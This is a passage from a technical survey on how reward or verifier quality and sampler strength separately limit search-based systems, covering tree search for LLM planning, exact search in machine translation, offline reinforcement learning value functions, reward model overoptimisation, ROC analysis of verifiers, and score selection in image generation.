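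Detecting a small interaction takes many tasks. With 200 separate tasks in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 6 points, which is larger than the interaction. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,200 tasks per cell. Using the same tasks in all four cells usually reduces the error, because hard tasks then lower the scores in every cell. Settings such as guidance strength should be tuned separately in each cell, or a good reward may score poorly because of a bad setting.

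*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind with more than two levels of reward quality. A language model wrote database queries and short programs for school maths problems. The low-compute sampler was best-of-N. The stronger ones were a tree search and a method that revised the best answer for up to ten rounds. The researchers scored each program by comparing its result with the correct one, then controlled the quality of the score by inverting it at random with a set probability.

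Best-of-N improved steadily as the score became more accurate. Tree search did worse than best-of-N and the revision method when the score was right 80% of the time or less, then improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. The revision method was usually no better than best-of-N until the score was perfect. So a stronger sampler can make results worse when the reward is poor, even if it improves them when the reward is good. The best real scorer tested, GPT-4-Turbo, ranked a correct program above an incorrect one about 76% of the time on database queries and 94% on maths. That model is now old, so the thresholds are more useful than its scores. The thresholds may not carry over exactly, because random inversions do less harm than a real scorer that makes the same mistake on every similar program.

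Their results also show a problem with using the true reward in a tree search. On one set of database questions, tree search with a perfect score solved 29.3% and the revision method solved 32.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues examined the 25 questions that only the revision method solved. In 12 of these, the tree search had picked the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. Early in the search, before any completion was correct, every partial query scored 0. A score that is perfect for finished queries can therefore still be a poor measure of partial ones, and the true-reward cells may understate what a tree search could do.

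*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) makes the same separation for image generation, treating the scorer and the search algorithm as separate design choices. It measures the compute used for search by counting runs of the image network. Its first experiment uses the benchmark's own quality measures as the score, and more search improves them substantially. The paper calls this a proof of concept, since a real system cannot search against the measure later used to evaluate it.

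### Comparing the best candidate with the selected one

If the low-compute sampler is best-of-N, its true-reward cell is the share of tasks on which at least one of the N candidates succeeds. In the invented example, a good candidate was available on 81% of tasks, and the learned reward selected one on 52%. Selection therefore lost 29 points, and on the remaining 19% of tasks none of the candidates was good. If a random pick would succeed on 40% of tasks, the learned reward gains 12 of the 41 points that selection could add, or about 29%.

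This calculation can make selection look worse than it is when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose each of eight routes has an even chance of success because people walk through the office unpredictably. At least one route will succeed 99.6% of the time, but a selector that has to choose in advance can't succeed more than 50% of the time. Driving each route several times in the simulator and comparing average results removes most of the gap due to luck.

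The calculation also works only when the system selects once per task. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to imitate recorded actions and had a separate critic choose among its proposals at every time step. On a task in which a simulated arm moves two cubes, the system succeeded 7.2% of the time with one proposal per step. Choosing at random among 32 proposals did no better, at 6.7%. Letting the critic choose between two raised success to 69%.

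If the critic had chosen between two complete attempts, each with a 7.2% chance of success, even perfect choices would have raised the success rate to only about 14%. Choosing at every step did far better because many small improvements added up. In a system like this, counting good candidates among complete runs would badly underestimate how much a better score could help, so the designer has to test the score by running the whole loop with it.

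### Exact search in machine translation

A 2019 study of machine translation shows why finding many search errors does not mean that better search will help. Here the score is the translation model's own log-probability for a sentence, the sampler is beam search, and the true reward is translation quality. The researchers estimated quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Beam search builds sentences from left to right, keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial translations after each token.

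*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the translation with the highest log-probability under the model. Every added token lowers a translation's log-probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below a complete one. For example, if beam search has found a translation with a log-probability of −9, the exact search can abandon any beginning that has already fallen to −9.5. It explores the remaining beginnings one branch at a time and raises the cutoff whenever it finds a better complete translation.

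On 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, beam search keeping ten partial translations at each step missed the translation with the highest model score 57.7% of the time. Exact search eliminated these errors but made the translations much worse, with a BLEU score of 2.1 compared with 30.3 for beam search. For 51.8% of the sentences, the translation with the highest model score was empty.

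The model scored empty translations highest because each added token lowers a translation's total probability. Suppose a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at every token. Its total probability is 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores higher. Consistent with this, the empty translation scored highest for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

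Beam search rarely keeps the empty translation for long. Stopping at the first token has a probability of 0.001 and competes with possible first words. If ten of those words are more probable, beam search drops the empty translation before the good one has accumulated its length penalty. These search errors made it harder to see the error in the objective. Larger beams reduced search errors but produced worse translations, because they were more likely to find outputs that were too short.

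This is why the test for a single case needs a plan that is better by the true reward. A designer who checked only whether beam search found the highest-scoring translation would have seen it fail on more than half the sentences, and changing the search to find those translations would have made the system almost useless.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried length normalisation, which divides the score by the sentence's length. They used 48% of the test set to keep the running time manageable. Their results, given in BLEU, form a crossed test with two imperfect scores.

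| Score | Beam search | Exact search | Gain from exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 37.0 | 27.2 | −9.8 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.3 | 36.4 | 0.1 |
| Gain from dividing by length | −0.7 | 9.2 | |

Dividing the score by length seems slightly harmful when tested only with beam search, but it adds 9.2 points with exact search. The best result in the table still comes from beam search with the original score, so normalisation corrected the preference for short sentences without making the score good enough to make exact search worthwhile. When the researchers forced exact search to produce translations as long as those from beam search, both scored 37.0, so search errors made no measurable difference once length was matched.

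Banning empty translations did not fix the problem. When translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, exact search often returned ones only slightly longer than that minimum. The model's scores favored short translations in general, and the empty translation was the most visible case.

Later work found that looking only at the top-scoring translation is too narrow a test of the score. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extended exact search to find the ten highest-scoring translations. The models ranked good translations above bad ones barely better than chance among these ten, but much better among randomly drawn translations. A score can therefore separate good candidates from bad ones in general and still fail among the few that a strong search returns.

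Some changes to training almost eliminated the empty translations but barely changed beam search results. In one English–German model, 64.7% of the highest-scoring translations were empty. Adding training sentences translated by a model cut that to 0.93%, while BLEU with beam search rose only from 27.2 to 28.1. Yan and colleagues warn that the new model's other top translations still left plenty of room for improvement. Someone who looked only at results from beam search, a weak sampler, would have missed both the original error and most of the repair.

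Search and scoring can also improve together. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) confirmed that, even with very large beams, ordinary translation models still had search errors on about 20% of German–English sentences. Models trained with a different objective, SCONES, and a suitable setting had fewer search errors and fewer cases in which the most probable translation was bad.

### Evidence that the value function is often not the limit

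The strongest evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning on recorded experience, where researchers had long blamed poor value functions. Park and colleagues tested that belief in 2024 by separately varying the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, the part that chooses actions. They completed 15,488 training runs across eight environments and arranged the results in grids they call data-scaling matrices. The value function is the limit if performance rises mainly with its data, while learning how to act is the limit if performance rises mainly with the policy's data.

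They also compared three ways of turning values into actions. Weighted imitation copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. The gradient method moves the policy's actions in the direction that increases their value and penalises the policy for straying from the recordings. Sample-and-select here chooses among single actions, rather than whole plans, from an imitation policy. The values are learned with SARSA, which estimates how well the recorded behaviour would do, or IQL, which tries to estimate the best result the recorded actions allow. Each score below is an average over a whole grid.

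| Task and value method | Weighted imitation | Gradient method | Sample-and-select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walking robot, changing how the system uses the values moves the score by up to 99 points, while changing how it learns them moves it by at most 15. In the large AntMaze, every way of using the values scores 0 with SARSA, and only changing how the system learns them helps. That task combines long routes, poor recordings and a reward only at the goal, so the values are harder to learn. The gradient method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method.

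Weighted imitation wastes much of what the value function has learned. It can only reweight the recorded actions, so its choices stay within their range. Because the weights are exponential, it can also end up learning from very few examples. A recorded action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$.

The data-scaling matrices also show that changing one setting can change what sets the limit. On an AntMaze task with varying goals, weighted imitation was always limited by policy data. The gradient method was limited by policy data when its penalty for straying was strong, and by value data when the penalty was weak. A designer who tested only weighted imitation would conclude that better values were useless on this task, when the problem was that weighted imitation hardly used them.

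Generalisation was the other major limit. Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a near-expert policy, both on recorded states and on states the robot reached by itself. When they continued training with fresh experience, errors on recorded states often stayed flat, while errors on the robot's own states fell. Errors on the robot's own states also predicted performance best. The measurement is imperfect because a good action can differ from the expert's, but the pattern held in many environments.

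Two remedies worked without a better method for learning values. Recordings that covered more states usually helped even when the recorded behaviour was worse. The other remedy adjusted each action while the robot was running:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the already learned value function and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This one-line change improved results on many tasks. Since it is a small form of gradient guidance, the improvement is direct evidence that a better sampler can get better results from the same score.

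### How later work changed the picture

Later studies also found that how a system uses its values matters, but their results differ on which way works best. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied robots that alternate between collecting a large batch of experience and learning from it. Sample-and-select clearly beat methods that train the policy directly on the value function, whereas the gradient method had usually been the best of the three in the 2024 experiments. The paper's explanation is that direct training gets more information from the value function, but that information becomes harmful when new and varied data shift the robot's actions.

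Results from Lin and colleagues also support sample-and-select. Over 30 simulated tasks, a policy trained together with an IQL critic had an average success rate of 47.9%. An imitation policy whose proposals were ranked by an IQL critic averaged 68.5%. On a set of button puzzles, the rates were 28% and 84%, respectively.

In some of their results, the critic mattered more. On the two-cube tasks, switching from the trained policy to selection raised success from 67% to 79%. Keeping selection but replacing the IQL critic with one that learns by combining shorter routes into longer ones lowered success to 26%. Across all 30 tasks, selection beat the matching trained policy by an average of about 21 points with the IQL critic, but only about 6 with the other critic. So the benefit of switching to selection depended heavily on the critic.

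In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) then asked what would limit these systems once the problems from the 2024 study were addressed. They used more flexible policies and up to a billion recorded time steps, and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. Standard methods still often stopped improving far below full success. All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves eight cubes.

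The researchers trace part of the failure to errors that build up in the value function. Most such methods train the value at one step to match the next reward plus their own estimate of the value at the following step, so errors in later estimates spread to earlier ones. To isolate this effect, they built a task like a combination lock, in which one wrong action sends the system back to the start. With 512 states, a method that looks one step ahead has to pass values back through about 512 estimates, while one that looks 64 steps ahead needs about eight.

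The one-step method had much larger errors against the true values, although its error on its own training target was similar. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that a value function is accurate over a long task. On the large robot tasks, looking several steps ahead improved many results with the same network and otherwise the same training method. This is close to changing only the score, so the value function does limit results on long tasks.

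The policy was also a limit. On the eight-cube task, imitation learning with no value function made some progress when one network chose intermediate goals and another chose actions to reach them. Only one method had meaningful success on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. It generated several intermediate goals and used a value function to choose among them.

*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes extracting a policy from values as often the key factor in final performance, but also calls value learning a key bottleneck for long, complex tasks. Both claims can be true if the limit moves: a system first has to use its values properly, and errors in those values matter more as tasks get longer.

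### Swapping guidance modules

A designer can replace the score cleanly only if the generator works with a score it was not trained with. In *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, Chen and Fleming (2025) tested this with two diffusion systems for controlling simulated robots, DQL and IDQL. DQL trains its generator with help from the value function, while IDQL trains its generator only to imitate and uses the values afterwards. They attached each system's guidance module, the network that estimates value, to the other system's generator without further training.

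Both hybrids reached a normalised score of about 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the original DQL, a difference well within the variation between runs. This supports swapping scores to diagnose a system. It doesn't show that the reward was unimportant, because both modules were learned and may have been about equally accurate. Neither was the true reward, so the experiment cannot show how far a much better score would have improved the results.

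Other tests in the same study show that the score mattered at least somewhat. Guidance made of pure noise completely disrupted training. Without guidance, performance on expert recordings of a running robot rose almost to the normal level and then fell. The early success is probably due to the expert recordings, since a generator that imitates them already proposes good actions.

In a separate experiment, Chen and Fleming trained a generator with one guidance module and ran it with another that differed only in its random starting point. The average score did not improve significantly, but the typical variance of the scores fell by 30% and the worst variance by 86%. They suggest that a system guided by its own estimates can reinforce its own mistakes, and that using a separately trained module prevents this. Comparing only average scores would miss this benefit, which matters for a robot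 whose rare failures are expensive.

### Choosing what to improve

Several test results together usually narrow the choice of repair, but no single test is enough to make it. The table assumes that the designer has tuned each combination fairly and tested enough tasks.

| What the tests show | Likely limit | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Known better plans score below failed ones, and the true reward helps with both samplers | Reward | Train or replace the score, using the misranked pairs as examples |
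| Known better plans score higher and appear in unguided draws, and a stronger sampler raises the true reward | Sampler | Draw more candidates or change the search method |
| Good plans almost never appear, even in a large number of unguided draws | Generator | Add training data that covers the missing plans |
| A stronger sampler raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward | Reward, with weak search hiding the error | Keep the weaker sampler until the score is better |
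| The true reward helps little with the cheap sampler and a lot with the strong one | Reward and sampler together | Test improvements to both at once |
| Candidates nearly always lead to the same outcome | Variety in the generator | Make proposals more varied before working on the score |

The change that brings the larger gain sometimes takes more time or computation. A better score may need months of human ratings, while a stronger sampler may need only a changed setting. Lin and colleagues generated their candidates in parallel, so increasing the number from one to 32 raised the typical time per decision only from 0.33 to 0.44 milliseconds. But the tree search that Chen and colleagues tested was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the simpler methods.

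A better scorer can also be slow. In image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found that scorers differed by up to 36 times in speed and nine times in memory. The slowest took almost as long to judge an image as the generator took to make one, about 0.8 seconds. In 16 seconds, a system could make and judge about 10 images with that scorer, or about 19 with one 36 times faster. The slower scorer is worth using only if it judges well enough to make up for having about half as many images to choose from.

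Sometimes it is more efficient to improve the scoring. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studied language models that look for answers by making many searches. Adding a second model to check the answers raised accuracy faster than putting the same kind of effort into more searching.

A system can also use a fast score to sort the candidates and a slow one to check only the most promising, an arrangement that *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) analyses. Suppose the fast score takes 0.02 seconds per candidate and the slow one takes 0.8. Checking 100 candidates with the slow score takes 80 seconds, while sorting them with the fast score and checking the top five takes six. This is worthwhile only if the fast score usually places a good candidate in the top five, which the designer can measure by running the slow score on all 100 for a sample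 of tasks.

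## How search magnifies errors in the final score

A score that is right on average can still be badly wrong about the candidate that search selects. Suppose the office robot's critic overrates some routes and underrates others, but the errors average to zero across all routes. Best-of-N is still more likely to select a route if the critic overrated it. Because of this *selection effect*, the winner's score tends to be too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of candidates.

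Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let $X$ be the true reward and $Z$ an independent error, each following a bell curve centred on zero. A candidate with a score of $\hat x$ then has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

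If true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of one point, error makes up half of the highest-scoring route's score on average. With 10 routes, that route has an average score of 2.2 but an average true reward of only 1.1. With 100 routes, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. The larger search overestimates the reward by more but still finds a better route on average. Errors like these reduce the benefit of searching without making the results worse.

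### When more candidates give worse results

The critic that misreads glass makes a different kind of error. Suppose 20% of the generator's routes reach the dock, 79% are plainly bad and score low, and 1% run into glass but receive the highest score of all. Best-of-N succeeds if it draws at least one good route and no glass route. The chance of drawing no glass is $0.99^N$, and $0.79^N$ is the chance that every route is plainly bad, so

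$$P(\text{success}) = 0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

The table compares this critic with one that overrates half as many routes, leaving 79.5% plainly bad, and with one that overrates none.

| Candidates (N) | 1% overrated | 0.5% overrated | None overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| 14 | 83% | 89% | 96% |
| 17 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 100% |

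Success with the original critic peaks at about 83% with 14 candidates. After that, each additional candidate is more likely to be a glass route that gets selected than the first good route in the set. With 69 candidates, there is an even chance that at least one is a glass route.

Halving the critic's error rate lifts the peak to about 90%, at 17 candidates. The better critic is also easier to tune, because any number of candidates from 10 to 36 beats the original critic's best result. But with four candidates it adds only about one percentage point, so someone who tested it on a small search might decide it wasn't worth having.

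A common test of a score, comparing random pairs of one good and one bad route, would also miss the problem. The original critic ranks the good route higher in 98.75% of these pairs, because only one bad route in 80 is a glass route. Yet with 100 candidates, the robot fails on nearly two thirds of its trips.

Improving the generator can help about as much as improving the critic. If the generator produced good routes 40% of the time instead of 20%, with glass routes still at 1%, success would peak at about 91% with only eight candidates. A smaller search is less likely to include a glass route for the critic to misjudge.

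### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* begins when a higher learned reward comes with a lower true reward. Measuring it with human raters is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward and used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons and used these smaller models to select a language model's answers.

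As the number of candidates rose, the gold reward increased and then fell. For best-of-N, the researchers fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

KL measures distance from the generator, as it does in the reward-tilted distribution. $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement, and $\beta$ gives the strength of the over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

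The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If a reward model's peak comes at 19 candidates, halving $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ would move the peak to about 8,000 candidates and double the gain there. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave better gold scores overall. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

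Changing the generator had less effect on when the decline began. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This suggests the reward model mostly determines how much search is safe, though the evidence comes from only two generators. Another limitation is that the gold model is itself a learned model, whose judgements are perfectly consistent, unlike people's.

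The decline also shows that independent, normally distributed errors cannot be the whole explanation, since with those alone the gold reward would never fall. Either the errors have a different distribution, or they depend systematically on the answers.

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model each possible answer as having an independent true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no way of using $M$ comparisons can raise the average reward by more than

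$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL distance from the generator, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. When $pM$ is 1,000, the data term limits the gain to $3.9\sigma$, and drawing more than about 5,400 candidates cannot raise the ceiling. Multiplying the data by a thousand raises that limit only to $5.4\sigma$.

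Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The close fit is a little surprising, because their theoretical model assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, while real reward models do generalise. If the rule holds widely, adding more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to improve a reward model that already has plenty.

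### Why reward error and coverage both matter

A designer usually measures a reward's error on typical outputs of the generator, but search looks for unusual ones. The lower bound that Huang and colleagues proved shows how much this can matter. In the worst case, any selection algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As before, $\varepsilon^2$ is the learned reward's mean squared error on the generator's own samples. The algorithm is meant to match $\pi^*$, a better way of choosing answers than the generator $p$. The coverage number is the average of $\pi^*(y)/p(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi^*$, and $C^*$ is an upper limit on it.

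Suppose the generator gives the best answer only 1% of the time, so the coverage number is 100. Suppose also that the learned reward is off by 0.2 for that answer and exact for all others. Its mean squared error is then $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$, so its root-mean-square error is 0.02. The error on the best answer is ten times larger, but it has little effect on the average because the generator rarely produces that answer.

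With these numbers, the lower bound on regret is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the typical error to 0.01 would halve the bound, and so would raising the probability of the best answer from 1% to 4%.

When $C^*$ is at least 16, the bound applies to any algorithm that can only draw samples and look up their probabilities and scores. More computation cannot overcome the bound, because two different true rewards can be consistent with all the information the algorithm gets.

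Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the regret of best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is the coverage number, and N has to be at least a constant times $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. In the glass example, if the critic scores good routes just below 1 and glass routes at 1, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01. With 100 candidates the second term reaches 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss at that point is 63 percentage points.

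Choosing the best N balances the two terms and gives a regret bound that scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Reducing the typical error to an eighth cuts this bound to a quarter, while the lower bound for all algorithms falls to an eighth. The researchers prove that best-of-N cannot close this gap in general, but a pessimistic selection rule, which is more cautious about high scores on rare answers, can.

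Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible when no answer has a ratio $\pi^*(y)/p(y)$ much larger than the average. Huang and colleagues suspect this held in their experiments, where every answer was either right or wrong. They tested four reward models with two selection rules, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, as the generator. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, compared with a single unguided answer, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates.

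| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Changing the reward model moved the best-of-N result by up to 19 points on GSM8K and 38 on MATH, while changing the selection rule moved it by at most 6.5 and 5 points. This is good evidence that the reward was the main limit in this comparison, although it covers four rewards and only two rules, and both rules choose from independent draws. The largest reward model was not the best one on MATH, so a designer can't choose one by size alone.

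### Why a small search does not predict a large one

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers often call the score a *verifier*. Its mistakes depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. The true positive rate, $T$, is the share of correct answers that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate, $F$, is the share of wrong answers that do. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots $T$ against $F$ as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

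Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, this curve and the generator's own accuracy determine how well two samplers do. One is best-of-N. The other is rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first that scores above a fixed threshold. If the generator is right with probability $\pi$, rejection sampling has an accuracy of

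$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

and needs $1/(T\pi + F(1-\pi))$ draws on average. In the glass example, a threshold just below the good routes accepts all of them and one bad route in 80. Rejection sampling then succeeds 95% of the time with an average of 4.8 draws, while best-of-N never gets above 83%. A glass route gains nothing from its extra-high score, since the sampler takes the first route that passes. But if the designer sets the threshold slightly too high, only glass routes pass and success falls to zero.

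The accuracy of best-of-N depends on the whole curve:

$$1 - (1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F))$$

Here $\psi(F)$ is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is $F$. The integral adds up the chances that a wrong answer wins at each possible score, with all $N-1$ other answers scoring lower. For the critic that misreads glass, this is exactly $0.99^N - 0.79^N$.

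With two candidates, all that matters is the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With very many candidates, only the strictest thresholds matter. If $m$ is the slope of the curve where it leaves the origin, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{m\pi}{m\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

The slope is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive a top score. When the generator is right 20% of the time, a slope of 10 gives 71% accuracy and a slope of 100 gives 96%. The glass routes make the slope zero, so accuracy eventually falls to zero.

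Comparing that critic with one that makes the opposite mistake shows how little a small search reveals. The second critic never overrates a bad route but gives one good route in 80 the lowest possible score. Both critics have an area under the curve of 0.9875.

| Candidates (N) | Overrates one bad route in 80 | Underrates one good route in 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
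| 14 | 83.2% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 100% |

With two candidates the critics perform exactly equally, and with three it would take tens of thousands of test tasks to tell them apart. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a score's accuracy has a limit below 100%, then however many candidates a designer has tested, other scores fit the results almost perfectly but have accuracy that approaches zero or 100% as candidates are added. If the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct, adding candidates never reduces the accuracy of best-of-N, so the decline to zero is impossible. The eventual gain is still unpredictable.

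In a test of the formulas, Qwen and Llama language models produced and scored 1,000 answers to individual maths questions. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy with up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion in small searches but fell behind in larger ones. The formulas fitted the results for individual questions closely, but the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated searches. The experiment is therefore a good test of the formulas, but weaker evidence of how accurately someone could estimate the curve in advance. The part of the curve near the origin is hard to estimate because a test set contains few wrong answers there.

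*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds how much success a search can lose when its verifier accepts wrong answers. The verifier only accepts or rejects, and the sampler returns a random accepted answer. Compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, this one lowers the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the average false positive rate. If that rate is one in 80, a search with four candidates loses at most 5 percentage points, but with 80 candidates the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. In large searches, success reaches a ceiling set by the false positives.

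The ROC results apply to a given generator accuracy, while the regret bounds mainly concern coverage. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the two approaches and shows that coverage and the ROC curve together determine exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

### Reward models for maths and legal questions

Majority vote is a useful baseline for testing a learned reward because it uses no reward. The system draws several answers and returns the most common one. A reward that cannot beat this baseline adds nothing to the information already in the generator's answers.

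*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with majority vote on 500 competition maths problems, using four generators and four reward models. With ten candidates, best-of-N usually beat majority vote by less than five percentage points. For the generator Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-N did worse than majority vote with every reward model. An oracle that picked a correct answer whenever there was one did far better than both methods, so the generators were producing correct answers that the reward models failed to select.

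The reward models helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. This makes sense because when most of the answers are correct, the majority vote is almost always right, and a reward model can only match it or wrongly overrule it. On hard problems, the correct answer is often in the minority, so finding it requires a good score.

Li and colleagues also found that as the number of candidates grew, selections switched more often from a correct answer to a wrong one. These switches were more frequent with the reward models than with voting. The wrong answers with the highest scores were mostly ones that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. The researchers suggest that the reward models were trained on few such rare answers, so a larger search produced more answers that the models could not score reliably. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, had a similar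 effect. Best-of-N became steadily less accurate, while the oracle's accuracy held up until the temperature passed 0.9.

In their results, neither the reward nor the sampler consistently mattered more. On the maths problems with Llama3.1-8B as the generator, replacing a reward model that scores whole answers with one that scores each step raised best-of-N from 47% to 62%. Majority vote scored 57%, so best-of-N beat it only with the step-scoring model. With Qwen2.5-3B, the same replacement lowered best-of-N from 65% to 61%, and changing the sampler had a larger effect. With the step-scoring model, a tree search reached 71%, and the researchers' own method reached 76%. That method adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, so a rare answer needs more than one lucky score to win. It also builds later attempts on the most promising early steps.

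Legal questions are a harder test, since many reward models learn from maths or general conversation. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) tested seven reward models on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. It compared best-of-N and tree search with majority vote, using up to 16 answers from Llama models of three sizes. Best-of-N with a general-purpose reward model and tree search with a multi-domain one beat majority vote on average only for the smallest Llama model, by about 1.4%.

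A better reward model, with 70 billion parameters and trained on legal as well as general data, improved best-of-16 results over majority vote by 4.5% for the 3-billion-parameter generator, 2.2% for the 8-billion one and 1.2% for the 70-billion one. Legal training made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so specialist data seems to help only when the reward model is large enough.

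The average for the largest generator combines very different results across tasks. On exam questions with 32 possible answers, best-of-N with the legal reward model beat the vote by 10.2%, and tree search with a large maths-trained model beat it by 12.4%. On the other four sets, which have two to eight options, the results ranged from a 4.7% loss to a 0.6% gain. Romano and colleagues attribute this to noisier voting when there are more possible answers. If so, learned rewards may be more useful for tasks such as route planning, where two candidates are almost never identical, so a simple vote is impossible.

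### Which qualities improve in image search

In image generation, the choice of score affects which qualities improve and by how much. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* compares three scores on 200 prompts. An aesthetic score rates visual appeal without considering the prompt, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the text, and ImageReward predicts which image people would prefer. In each row of the table, the sampler drew 390 images and kept the best one according to the score named on the left. The last row uses the average of each image's ranks under the three scores.

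| Score used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Average rank | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Each score improves most when the sampler selects by it. But selecting for appeal produced images that matched their prompts less well than unselected ones, and selecting for prompt match made images less attractive. Researchers call this *verifier hacking*, because the search exploits the biases of the score instead of finding better images. Beam search, a stronger sampler, did not prevent it. With the aesthetic score, it raised appeal further, to 7.75, but prompt match stayed at 0.67.

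Averaging the ranks improved all three measures, though each improved less than when it was the only target. An image had to do well on several scores with different weaknesses, so exploiting a weakness in one score was no longer enough for it to be selected. Optimizing for ImageReward alone also did not worsen the other two measures.

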